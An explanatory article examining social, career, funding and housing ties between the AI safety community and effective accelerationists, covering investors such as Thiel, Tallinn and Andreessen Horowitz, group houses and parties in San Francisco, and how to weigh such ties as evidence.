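# Social and career ties between AI safety and accelerationist circles

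## The two circles and what counts as a tie between them

The AI safety and accelerationist circles argue in public about how fast companies should build advanced artificial intelligence. The AI safety circle consists of people who work on, fund or campaign about the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Accelerationists argue that companies should develop AI faster and with few or no restrictions, and they insult the other side with names such as "doomer" and "decel" (for decelerationist). Yet many people in both groups live around San Francisco, work in the same industry and know some of the same investors, and a few have switched sides. Some critics conclude that the quarrel takes place within a single social world. Testing that conclusion requires defining who belongs to each circle and what counts as a tie between them.

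### The AI safety circle

The older circle grew up around a small research institute and a few blogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova dates the institute's focus on the dangers of AI to 2005. In 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in reasoning, and the forum LessWrong grew out of it. The community that formed around these sites calls itself rationalist and is centred in Berkeley.

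Effective altruism (EA), a movement to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, joined the rationalists in this concern. It took shape around 2009 with global poverty as its main cause, and many of its leading figures and grantmakers later turned to threats to humanity's long-term future, chiefly AI. EA is now a main source of money and staff for AI safety. EA-linked money also supports journalism about AI. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for new AI journalists, Justen discloses working for a centre for AI journalism that has funding from Coefficient Giving, the large EA-linked grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

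For years technology entrepreneurs supported this research, and Asparouhova compares them to financiers who support the arts. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the founder of the AI company Stability AI were among those who signed it. The circle therefore has a core of people who have known one another for a decade or more, and a larger outer group of people who signed a letter. Many others who worry about AI are not part of the circle.

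### Effective accelerationism and the techno-optimist investors

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in small late-night audio rooms on Twitter (now X). Two of its founders described its origins to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in a live audio conversation, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). One was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and posted as "Beff Jezos". The other used the name bayeslord. They recalled rooms of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning, where the regulars bonded by mocking effective altruists and AI safety. One of the regulars came up with the name "effective accelerationism" as a play on "effective altruism".

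Verdon announced the movement in a May 2022 tweet that he later admitted was partly a joke. That July, he and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), a list of propositions drawn from thermodynamics and economics. They set e/acc against the "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what human minds can do.

The founders' recollections suggest that e/acc started among readers of the AI safety literature and their friends. Verdon told Andreessen that e/acc was partly a response to talented friends who had read too much LessWrong and despaired of the future. Bayeslord had taken seriously a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a central author for the AI safety circle, and recoiled from the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discussed in it. Both founders were promoting the movement, so their accounts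 may be tidier than the events.

Investors took an interest within about a year. Andreessen told the founders that he was an "un-ironic accelerationist" but wasn't sure he was a full effective accelerationist. In October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes as a formal statement of a view that technology executives and posters such as Jezos already held. Asparouhova writes that e/acc also caught the attention of others, including Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and the co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom. Some of them put "e/acc" in their online names or profiles. In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Verdon, whom Fortune (2023) described as the founder of Extropic, an AI hardware start-up then working largely out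 of public view.

Forerunners of both circles argued with one another on the transhumanist and Extropian mailing lists of the 1990s, whose members hoped to remake the human condition through technology. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom all took part, as did libertarian enthusiasts for rapid progress. Verdon's company takes its name from the Extropians' vocabulary.

### The claim that they are one milieu

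In a December 2023 Truthdig essay, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres imagined a map of ideologies five feet square and placed accelerationism and EA "about an inch apart". Torres placed AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers, about three feet from both. Torres called the quarrel between accelerationists and the AI safety side a "family dispute".

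That argument is mostly about doctrine, but it is also about people. Torres pointed out that Yudkowsky began as an accelerationist and that his institute's original mission was to speed up the arrival of AI. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Sam Altman as head of OpenAI in November 2023, had described himself as a doomer who was "basically e/acc" about everything except human-level AI. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, had joked that "doomer" is the word for someone who is e/acc about everything but a few terrible technologies.

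These examples are not equally strong evidence of ties. Yudkowsky's history is a fact about the path he took. Shear and Bensinger used a fashionable label to make a point about their own opinions, and their remarks are not evidence that either of them knew, funded or worked with any accelerationist.

Molly White, a writer critical of the technology industry, reached a similar verdict by different reasoning. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed in the weeks after the upheaval at OpenAI, White argued that both movements give a philosophical gloss to Silicon Valley's usual pursuit of money and growth. In White's account, both flatter the wealthy people who adopt them and draw attention away from harms AI is already causing and toward a hypothetical superintelligence. White conceded that some effective altruists live modestly and give away much of their income. White also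 warned against treating the debate as two-sided, because the vast majority of people who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists.

The two critics' claims imply somewhat different ties. If Torres is right that the two circles are a family, they should have common origins, members who still know each other, and people who change sides but keep their friends. White's account could hold even if the two circles served the same industry and took money from the same funds but never socialized. A third explanation is that any two factions of one industry in one city will share investors and employers. Distinguishing it from the other two requires a baseline, which is the number of ties we would expect if the two sides had no special connection.

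Asparouhova offers a reason to doubt that e/acc is simply a breakaway from the safety world. Many of the technologists who adopted the label did not work on AI, and were attracted by its defence of the technology industry after years of public criticism. They may have joined e/acc without ever being involved in LessWrong or EA.

### Who belongs to e/acc

Ties between AI safety and e/acc can be counted only if e/acc exists as a group, and *What is up with e/acc* (Katja Grace, 2026) questions whether it does. Grace, an AI safety researcher, had been discussing with someone whom a planned documentary should interview as a voice for e/acc. Another recent film had given Verdon perhaps more screen time than any other optimist, and Grace could think of very few other notable members. The three or so whom Grace had met each held unusual views, and Grace was unsure whether e/accs talked to one another.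 Grace suspected that e/acc "barely exists" and proposed several reasons why it looks larger than it is: it annoys its opponents, who keep talking about it; journalists want an opposing side to quote; and people who enjoy trolling adopt the label because it makes such a good villain.

The replies on LessWrong disagree. One reader called e/acc a brief meme that had died, citing the end of the large e/acc meetups in London, though smaller ones continue under other names. A self-described e/acc answered that the group is decentralised, with widely differing opinions, and claimed to know many members on X who do not always use the name. Others thought that a great many people in technology hold the e/acc view of AI without having adopted the label. Another reader knew of no e/acc among the most senior people at the main AI companies. A reader commenting on the copy of the post in Grace's newsletter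 compared e/acc to the many other internet ideologies ending in "/acc", each with about ten posters.

This evidence is thin, because it consists of impressions from people who chose to comment, mostly on the other circle's forum. But the London meetups count against the strongest version of Grace's doubt, since people who meet in person are a group of some kind. So does Baker-White's (2023) Forbes profile, *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, which reported several dozen prominent Silicon Valley figures aligning themselves with e/acc in late 2023. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, describes the movement's following in 2024 as a mixture of founders of small start-ups, far-right posters seeking attention and well-known venture capitalists, and describes the movement itself as mostly dead two years later. Most likely, e/acc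 was a small, loose group for two or three years, and many more people shared its main conclusion.

For that reason, the label is a poor test of membership, and what a person argues in public is a better one. The label would exclude an investor who campaigns against AI regulation under his own name and include a teenager who added "e/acc" to a profile for fun. Judged by his public arguments, Andreessen is an accelerationist whether or not he counts as a "full" e/acc.

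The AI safety circle is also hard to define. Grace remarked that it includes people who want all AI development to stop and people who want Anthropic, an AI company, to take over the world as fast as possible. The two circles can also overlap. A LessWrong commenter described e/accs who work in AI safety and prefer practical research close to the study of how models work internally.

### The people in neither circle

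A larger difficulty is how to classify the staff of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of these employees neither campaign about catastrophe nor publicly argue for acceleration. Grace thought that the real opposition to AI safety might look like an OpenAI employee who has heard of AI risk but has never got round to thinking about it. Such a person does capabilities work, which aims directly to make AI systems more powerful or useful. They may well speed up AI more than Beff Jezos's posts do, but that does not make them an accelerationist in the sense that matters for a claim about two rival camps.

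The choice of whom to call an accelerationist has a large effect on any count of ties. In an invented example, a lab employs 1,000 people, of whom 50 belong to the AI safety circle and 5 argue publicly for acceleration. The number of pairs of colleagues who link the two circles is 50 × 5, or 250. If the remaining 945 employees also count as accelerationists because they build AI for a living, the number of pairs rises to 50 × 950, or 47,500, which is 190 times as many, even though no relationships have changed. A critic who counts everyone at a lab as an accelerationist will therefore find the two circles deeply entangled, but that finding would mostly restate the fact that safety researchers work at AI companies.

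### Kinds of tie

A tie is a recorded link between people or organisations, and some ties reveal much more than others. An online follow is the weakest kind. It takes one click, the other person need not follow back, and people follow their opponents to argue with them or laugh at them.

Attending the same event takes more effort, but the contact may last only an evening. A guest at the e/acc party in San Francisco in November 2023 might have been a supporter, a reporter or a curious opponent. Debates bring opponents together by design. A reader of *The slow death of the accelerationist* mentions one between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who wants to prioritize technologies that protect people.

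Shared investors are harder to rank, because the strength of the tie depends more on the size of the investor's stakes and their part in running the companies than on the shared funding itself. An investor who puts a large part of a fortune into both sides, and sits on boards in both, can pass information and influence between them. A venture fund with small stakes in hundreds of companies passes on very little, and the founders it backs may never learn of one another.

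A shared employer usually means regular contact and pay from the same source, though in a company of several thousand people two employees may never speak. Sharing a home is the strongest of these ties, because housemates choose one another and meet every day. It is also the hardest to document without prying, so the public record is incomplete and over-represents people who wrote about their own houses.

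### Changing jobs and changing positions

A crossing is a move from one circle to the other, and there are two kinds. In a role crossing, a person takes a job on the other side, for instance by leaving safety research for capabilities work. In an advocacy crossing, a person starts to publicly argue for the other side's position. Either can happen without the other. Yudkowsky, for example, made an advocacy crossing while staying at the same institute. He first wanted to speed up AI and later called for a ban on it.

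These distinctions are hardest to apply to safety researchers at frontier labs. A researcher who leaves a nonprofit to look for signs of deception in a lab's models now shares an employer with hundreds of people who do capabilities work, and with any accelerationists who work there. If their public views stay the same, the move is not an advocacy crossing. It is not a role crossing either, because the direct aim of the new job is still to find dangerous behaviour.

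A critic can fairly object that judging a job by its direct aim is too easy on safety researchers at labs. Their work makes a lab's products easier to sell and its reputation easier to defend, and they may own shares that rise in value as the lab grows. Some projects also serve safety and the product equally. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces one kind of risk and improves the product, and its inventor may not be able to say which aim came first. The test works for clear cases but not for projects like this, which is a reason to report safety jobs at labs separately from both capabilities jobs and safety jobs elsewhere.

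If the same researcher later joins the team that trains the lab's next, larger model, that is a role crossing, even if they keep warning publicly about catastrophe. It is an advocacy crossing if they stay on the safety team but begin to argue that governments should leave AI companies alone so that they can build faster.

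## Investors who have funded both sides

Funding can link the two circles even when nobody changes jobs. Several of the richest backers of AI safety have also invested in companies that build advanced AI. Some feared AI and bought into a lab hoping to influence it. Others changed their minds and came to oppose the people they had once funded. Venture capital firms usually spread their money over many AI companies because any one of them might succeed.

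An investor who funds both a safety nonprofit and a frontier lab links AI safety and accelerationist circles only if the investor or someone at the lab campaigns for acceleration, because working at a frontier lab does not make someone an accelerationist.

### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summit

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the venture firm Founders Fund, comes closest to having funded both circles. He was an early supporter of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his foundation gave it more than $1 million over the years. A Southern Methodist University speaker biography lists the institute's AI research among the causes he funds, along with press freedom and the Seasteading Institute, whose goal is to build communities at sea.

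Thiel also helped Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil start the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the institute ran from 2006 to 2012. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. The summits drew both people who looked forward to the singularity and people who feared it.

These contacts led Thiel to DeepMind, a London start-up that was one of the first companies to set out to build AGI. Hagey (2025) recounts that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped the company reach Thiel, whose Founders Fund invested in its first round. Yudkowsky already saw AI as a danger when he helped DeepMind find funding. Hagey also traces the idea for OpenAI partly to conversations between Thiel and Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress. Thiel was among the backers who pledged money to OpenAI when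 it launched in December 2015.

Thiel later turned against the people he had supported. In private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, he described the Antichrist of this century as a luddite who wants to stop all science, according to recordings The Washington Post obtained. He gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

Thiel's history is good evidence for Torres's picture of a family that fell out, because he knew these people and his money mattered to a small institute. But he gave the money roughly a decade before the attacks, and before e/acc or Anthropic existed, so the gifts are weak evidence of who funds whom today.

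### Jaan Tallinn's attempt to steer the labs

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has deliberately funded safety groups and labs at the same time. He found Yudkowsky's essays in about 2008 and wrote his own software to put them in order. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, they met in March 2009 and talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco's airport. The conversation convinced Tallinn, who went on to co-found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. In an April 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he also described supporting the team that revived LessWrong.

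Meanwhile, Tallinn was buying into AI companies. His fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. He met Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic, through MIRI. When Amodei and others left OpenAI to start Anthropic, Tallinn got in touch immediately. In May 2021, Anthropic announced that he had led its first large funding round, worth $124 million (Anthropic, 2021).

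Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He reasoned that if a lab was going to raise money anyway, it would be better for the money to come from someone who worried about the risks. He admitted he was ambivalent about Anthropic, because even a careful new lab would add to the competition and could speed up AI. He turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy.

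Tallinn has called on governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train new models, which would hurt the labs he part-owns. This counts against the sceptical view that his stated motive is a convenient one for a man whose shares have risen enormously.

By 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign the pause letter. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark answered that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Three years later Tallinn told Manifold that each investor's influence had shrunk as Anthropic grew. He had played no direct part in its decision to hold back Mythos, its most capable model at the time, and he doubted he could make any company do something it did not want to do.

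He also described how the labs had undone one another's plans. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had hoped to build a comfortable lead and then use it to make AI safe. That became impossible once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI joined the race. People who feared AI had helped to start or fund all three.

### Dustin Moskovitz and FTX

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has given far more to AI safety than Thiel did. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) puts his and Cari Tuna's donations to all causes at more than $4 billion, including over $600 million in 2025. Much of that money passes through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which was funding AI safety before OpenAI existed.

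Open Philanthropy used a grant to seek influence over a lab, much as Tallinn used investments. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz himself invested in Anthropic in the 2021 funding round that Tallinn led. He may have had the same aim, but the investment alone does not establish his motive. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an online profile compiled from other sources, reports that he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. If so, they no longer profit personally from those shares, although the causes they support still benefit when Anthropic does well.

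Some campaigners think the investment has affected the giving. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions* reports the accusation and discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Even if Elmore is right, the dispute is about which part of the safety circle gets money, and no accelerationist receives any.

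The cryptocurrency exchange FTX played a larger but briefer part in funding Anthropic. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist, and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, promised grants to EA-aligned nonprofits. In 2022 he led Anthropic's next round, which raised $580 million according to Anthropic and included another investment from Tallinn. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) gives Bankman-Fried's own investment as $500 million. FTX collapsed that November, hurting nonprofits that had counted on its grants.

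FTX's collapse also shows how quickly a tie through shareholding can lose its meaning, because shares that had linked Anthropic to an effective altruist passed to ordinary financial firms. In 2024 the managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold two-thirds of its Anthropic shares to 24 buyers for $884 million. The Block reported that an Abu Dhabi investment company took more than half of these, while the trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity bought smaller amounts. The rest sold for about $452 million a few months later, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*.

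Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried all funded safety groups and Anthropic, but whether they funded "both sides" depends on which side Anthropic is on. Its spending places it closer to the safety circle. Transformer reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs political candidates who support AI safety regulation. Transformer also expects little of the money that Anthropic's employees give away to go to groups pushing for less regulation. People who think any frontier lab accelerates AI will find this unconvincing, because Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world. But that objection is to what the company does, and it does not show that these three investors funded anyone who campaigns for acceleration.

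### Elon Musk as donor, founder and rival

Elon Musk has warned about AI while repeatedly choosing to build it. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. That December he co-founded OpenAI, partly as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. He left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed the pause letter and incorporated an AI company, xAI, which he announced that July. xAI now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

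Musk co-founded OpenAI within a year of his gift and signed the letter while he was setting up xAI, so the dates do not fit a change of mind from donor to builder. A pause in the largest projects would have given a newcomer time to catch up, so critics had grounds to question why he signed. But he later endorsed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, including xAI. Musk races to build AI but also asks the state to regulate it, so on this evidence he is not an accelerationist.

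### Andreessen Horowitz and Mirendil

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, is a clearer case. Andreessen is the best-known accelerationist investor, so an investment by his firm in a company from the safety circle would be the kind of tie critics have in mind. Mirendil, a San Francisco start-up, looks at first like an example.

In June 2026 Mirendil announced that it had raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation. The venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins led the round, and the chipmaker Nvidia joined it. Mirendil's two founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, had come from Anthropic. The Next Web (2026) dates their departure to December 2025, while *Don’t Be Afraid of Self-Improving AI, Says a16z-Backed Startup Mirendil* (Wright, 2026) dates it to January. On the surface, then, a leading accelerationist's firm has funded two people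 from the most safety-minded of the labs.

Mirendil founders Neyshabur and Mehta both worked at Anthropic. Neyshabur led a team on scientific reasoning there after more than five years at Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026) adds that he co-invented SAM, an algorithm that improves the quality of AI models' output. Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's system for automating its own research, at first working alone. In the venture firm's announcement, *Investing in Mirendil*, Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) name two other team members: Shayan Salehian, an engineer from xAI, and Tara Rezaei, a recent MIT graduate. The jobs these accounts describe are capabilities work. None of the accounts mentions safety work,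 though a profile meant to impress investors might leave out a safety project.

Mirendil is training models to do AI research, including proposing experiments, writing and running the code, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Wright describes the goal as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable versions of itself. Many in the safety circle regard that as one of the most dangerous uses of AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for international oversight of it. Mirendil complains that a few rich labs keep the technology to themselves. Bornstein and Aubakirova similarly note that Anthropic's Fable 5 model blocked advanced AI research along with bioweapons and cyberattacks.

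Mirendil therefore ties an accelerationist investor to former frontier-lab staff but, on present evidence, not to the safety circle. Counting it as a safety tie would mean treating everyone who has worked at Anthropic as a safety researcher.

At least one of Andreessen Horowitz's investments ties it to AI safety circles. In September 2024 it joined a $1 billion investment in Safe Superintelligence, whose co-founder Ilya Sutskever had jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people. But the firm's other investments suggest an ordinary motive. It also invested in xAI and led a $2 billion round for Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, which Reuters reported had no revenue or products at the time. A firm that backs so many well-known researchers leaving the big labs is likely to eventually back one who worked on safety.

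Andreessen Horowitz's political spending on AI favours one side. The firm is a main funder of Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation. The committee has campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator supported by Public First Action, the group Anthropic favours. Venture funds invest in companies they expect to grow, so the firm's political donations are a better guide than its investments to which circle it belongs to.

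### Why a shared investor is weak evidence

Critics can produce long lists of investors that the two circles have in common, partly because the number of pairs of firms an investor links grows much faster than the number of firms it holds. An investor with *n* holdings links *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so one with 100 holdings links 4,950. In most of those pairs, the two firms have nothing to do with each other.

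The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution* puts Tallinn's portfolio at nearly 180 start-ups, including about half a dozen labs that do fundamental AI research. With 180 holdings, he would link 16,110 pairs of companies. Anthropic and DeepMind, which he deliberately tried to influence, are one of those pairs, and a simple count gives their link the same weight as one between two makers of office software.

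One correction is to give each link a weight of 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of firms in the portfolio. The physicist Mark Newman used the same weighting in 2001 to study scientists who write papers together, reasoning that a paper's only two authors probably know each other better than two people on a list of a hundred. Each firm in a portfolio has links to *n* − 1 others, so the weights of its links always add up to 1, and the total for the whole portfolio is *n*/2. Doubling the number of holdings doubles this total, whereas it roughly quadruples the number of pairs in a large portfolio.

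| Holdings | Pairs of firms | Weight of each link | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.11 | 5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.010 | 50 |
| 180 | 16,110 | 0.0056 | 90 |

The correction can reverse which of two investors appears to connect the circles more strongly. Suppose a fund has 100 holdings, of which people from the safety circle run four and accelerationists run five. The fund creates 4 × 5, or 20, links between the circles, while a private investor with only two holdings, one on each side, creates one. After weighting, the fund's links add up to 20/99, or about 0.2, and the private investor's link counts as 1. The private investor's connection is now about five times as strong, which is more sensible because someone with two investments probably knows both companies well.

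A popular company has so many investors that it may share one with another company by chance, even if nobody at the two companies has ever met. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, reports that Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors. If an accelerationist start-up had ten investors, each with an independent 10 percent chance of also holding Anthropic shares, the probability that at least one held them would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Jane Street is an actual example of a shared investor. It bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares and also invested in Thinking Machines, whose funding round Andreessen Horowitz led.

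Weighting by the number of holdings ignores the size of each stake, board seats and voting rights. It gives Tallinn's link between Anthropic and DeepMind a weight of 1/179, although he led Anthropic's first round and was on DeepMind's board. A measure that included these factors would give most of Anthropic's current investors very little weight. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that no venture firm owns more than 5 percent of the company, and that its seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the shareholder votes.

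## Group houses and parties in the Bay Area

Shared homes and parties are better evidence of who knows whom than shared investors are, since an investor can own shares in two companies whose staff never meet. In the San Francisco Bay Area, there is good evidence that AI safety people live with one another and fair evidence that accelerationists gather with one another, but much thinner evidence that the two groups mix. Journalists who write about AI's social life there often describe both circles in the same article, so readers can easily come away thinking that everyone goes to the same parties.

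### Shared homes in the safety circle

A group house is a large home that friends or like-minded strangers rent together. Jeremy Nixon has run several. In *Dreamers and Doomers*, an interview filmed for a documentary in early 2026, he told Hsu that the arrangement lets people live in a mansion for a reasonable rent. They can also hold parties, reading groups and coding events there that wouldn't fit in a one-bedroom apartment.

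Group houses have been part of rationalist life for years. Nixon remembers the Berkeley ones of 2016 and 2017 as places where people wrote blog posts but rarely started companies. Dodds wrote in The Independent soon after the upheaval at OpenAI that effective altruists cluster in group houses and at their own social functions (*Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*).

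*Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024), a New Yorker report on the Berkeley safety scene, is the best-known account of this community. It opens in the apartment of Katja Grace, the researcher who later wondered whether e/acc exists. Marantz found a small group of people who are closely involved in one another's lives.

Many of these people also share an office. Steve Hsu recorded an episode of his podcast, Manifold, at FAR Labs, a Berkeley office with room for 120 AI safety researchers. A researcher in Berkeley can therefore spend workdays, evenings and weekends among people who share the same worry about AI.

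None of this is evidence of contact with accelerationists, and it probably leaves less time for such contact. Nixon told Hsu that the groups in Berkeley include or exclude people according to their beliefs. He dislikes that scene and may be exaggerating, but if he is even partly right, an accelerationist would struggle to get a room in one of these houses.

### Parties for accelerationists

There is less evidence of accelerationists living together. The Free Press reported in December 2023 that the e/acc community, which grew out of online audio rooms, still bonded mostly online, although many of its members lived in or near San Francisco. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for people to have more children, had hoped to find allies in e/acc. He told Dodds that it didn't seem to have any conferences, meetings or foundations.

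Collins was not entirely right, because Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer and e/acc supporter, had recently organised a gathering of about 65 people. Dodds reports that well-known start-up founders and investors attended, but does not identify anyone there from the safety circle.

The "Keep AI Open" party of 6 November 2023 was much bigger. It took place at 1015 Folsom, a San Francisco nightclub, on the night of OpenAI's first developer conference. Kevin Roose covered it for The New York Times. According to Dodds, hundreds of people came and Verdon's company, Extropic, was a co-sponsor. Supporters danced under banners reading "Accelerate or die" and "Come and take it". The second is an old slogan of American gun owners that e/acc supporters apply to the chips that train AI.

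The banners and the sponsor show which side the party was for, but not who the guests were. The Fader's *Grimes DJs at a “Keep AI open” party but says she disagrees* (2023) describes the event as an "unofficial official" afterparty for the OpenAI conference. Some guests had probably come to town to learn about OpenAI's products and wanted a night out. Counting every guest as an accelerationist would overstate the size of the movement.

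The musician Grimes, who was the DJ, told the crowd that she disagreed with the sentiment of the party and that people needed to find safer ways to handle AI, according to MusicTech's *Grimes performs at event calling for looser AI rules*. She said she had wanted to play in "enemy territory" to encourage a healthy discussion. This is real contact between the two circles, but a weak tie, because Grimes is a celebrity with an opinion about AI and her words suggest that she did not expect many people there to agree with her.

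Grimes was also a guest at a later party in San Francisco for Nick Land, the British philosopher often called the father of accelerationism. According to VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment*, other guests included Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace democracy with a monarch who governs like a chief executive; Max Novendstern, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Worldcoin with Sam Altman; and Justin Murphy, a writer who calls himself an accelerationist. VICE does not identify any of the guests as a safety researcher.

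Some e/acc supporters meet for reasons that have little to do with AI. Chris Prucha, a co-founder of Notion, told The Free Press that the movement's first physical manifestation was GrowSF, a nonprofit that campaigns for more housing and better-funded police in San Francisco. Another supporter, Augustus Doricko, runs a cloud-seeding company and spends much of his time among the factories and laboratories of El Segundo, near Los Angeles. People who socialize mainly around city politics or hardware could go years without meeting anyone who works on AI safety.

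### AGI House

The most likely places to find both circles together are hacker houses, group houses for people who write software and start companies. One of the best known is AGI House in San Francisco, which Nixon co-founded after doing research at Google Brain. It has held parties for 300 people and hackathons for 200, where teams build something in a day or a weekend.

Nixon is hard to classify, but his public arguments are much closer to those of the accelerationists than to those of the safety circle. He told John Greer, who was making the documentary with Hsu, that he doesn't take sides and still sees himself as an effective altruist of the original kind, who thinks the best way to save lives is to build superintelligence. But he also said that the size threshold in SB 1047, the California safety bill, was unreasonable. He mainly fears that public anxiety and regulation will do to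 AI what they did to nuclear power.

He nonetheless knows the safety circle well. He was reading LessWrong in 2011, and he discussed machine learning with Yudkowsky around 2017. He recalled trying to convince people at Yudkowsky's institute that some of their theoretical work was irrelevant to machine learning. At Google he worked on measuring whether a model's confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong, partly because he hoped this would prevent accidents with more powerful systems.

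According to Nixon, AGI House was inspired partly by a conversation between Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, and Andrej Karpathy, who had led the team behind Tesla's self-driving software. Karpathy and Nixon went on to set up an earlier AGI House together. This link to Anthropic is much weaker than one through a resident of the house.

Nixon designed the house partly in reaction to Berkeley. He wanted "group house culture, but with productive action", so he looked for residents who would start companies or make discoveries. About 70 people have lived with him over the years. Those he described to Hsu are mostly founders, such as Anton Osika, whose company Lovable makes software that builds websites from written descriptions. Nixon borrowed the format of the rationalist house, but that doesn't mean many rationalists moved in.

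He also said that effective altruists and e/accs have much more in common with each other than with someone who has an ordinary job. He has spent years around both groups, but here he was talking about their unusual beliefs about the future. Critics who see a single milieu might quote the remark as support, but people can hold equally strange beliefs without socializing with each other.

### Richard Ngo's housemates

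The clearest published case of the two circles sharing a home involves Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind. When he moved to San Francisco to join OpenAI, he lived in a group house of 25 to 30 people, too many for him to keep track of. He told Hsu that "Jeremy" ran the house and that Hsu had probably already talked to him. Ngo almost certainly meant Nixon.

The two men shared a kitchen, and Nixon recalled that they also wrote a book-length text together about Peter Thiel's theory that technological progress has stalled outside computing. This is a strong tie, because writing something that long together takes a good deal of time and trust.

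It is weaker evidence about e/acc. Ngo left DeepMind in about 2020 and spent a year on a philosophy doctorate before joining OpenAI, so he probably moved into the house in 2021, the year before Verdon announced the movement. Both men had also grown up reading LessWrong, so someone who met them then might have seen two young men with the same intellectual background. One of them later became more worried about regulation than about AI. The household eventually broke up.

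Hsu interviewed Ngo at Ngo's home, a different group house in San Francisco. The interview does not list the other residents or their views. Hsu guessed that people in the city often live with someone from a rival lab, such as an Anthropic employee with an OpenAI employee. That may well be true, and it would help news travel between the labs. But such a house would not necessarily connect AI safety and accelerationist circles, because most lab employees belong to neither.

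### How many people connect the circles

In 2024 Ngo described himself as one of "the handful of people" who most strongly bridge the safety and accelerationist communities socially. He was arguing that safety advocates had helped turn e/acc from a group of anonymous posters into a political force by proposing rules that gave it an enemy. When asked for more evidence, he said he couldn't think of any that others could easily check, but that his position between the two communities gave him many impressions.

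The remark is good evidence that some contact exists, because Ngo was describing his own social life, but it is weaker evidence of how many others have similar contacts. Ngo put himself among the people who bridge the circles most strongly, a group that would be small even if hundreds of others had one accelerationist friend each. He also had a reason to stress how unusual his position was, since he was offering it in place of evidence he could cite.

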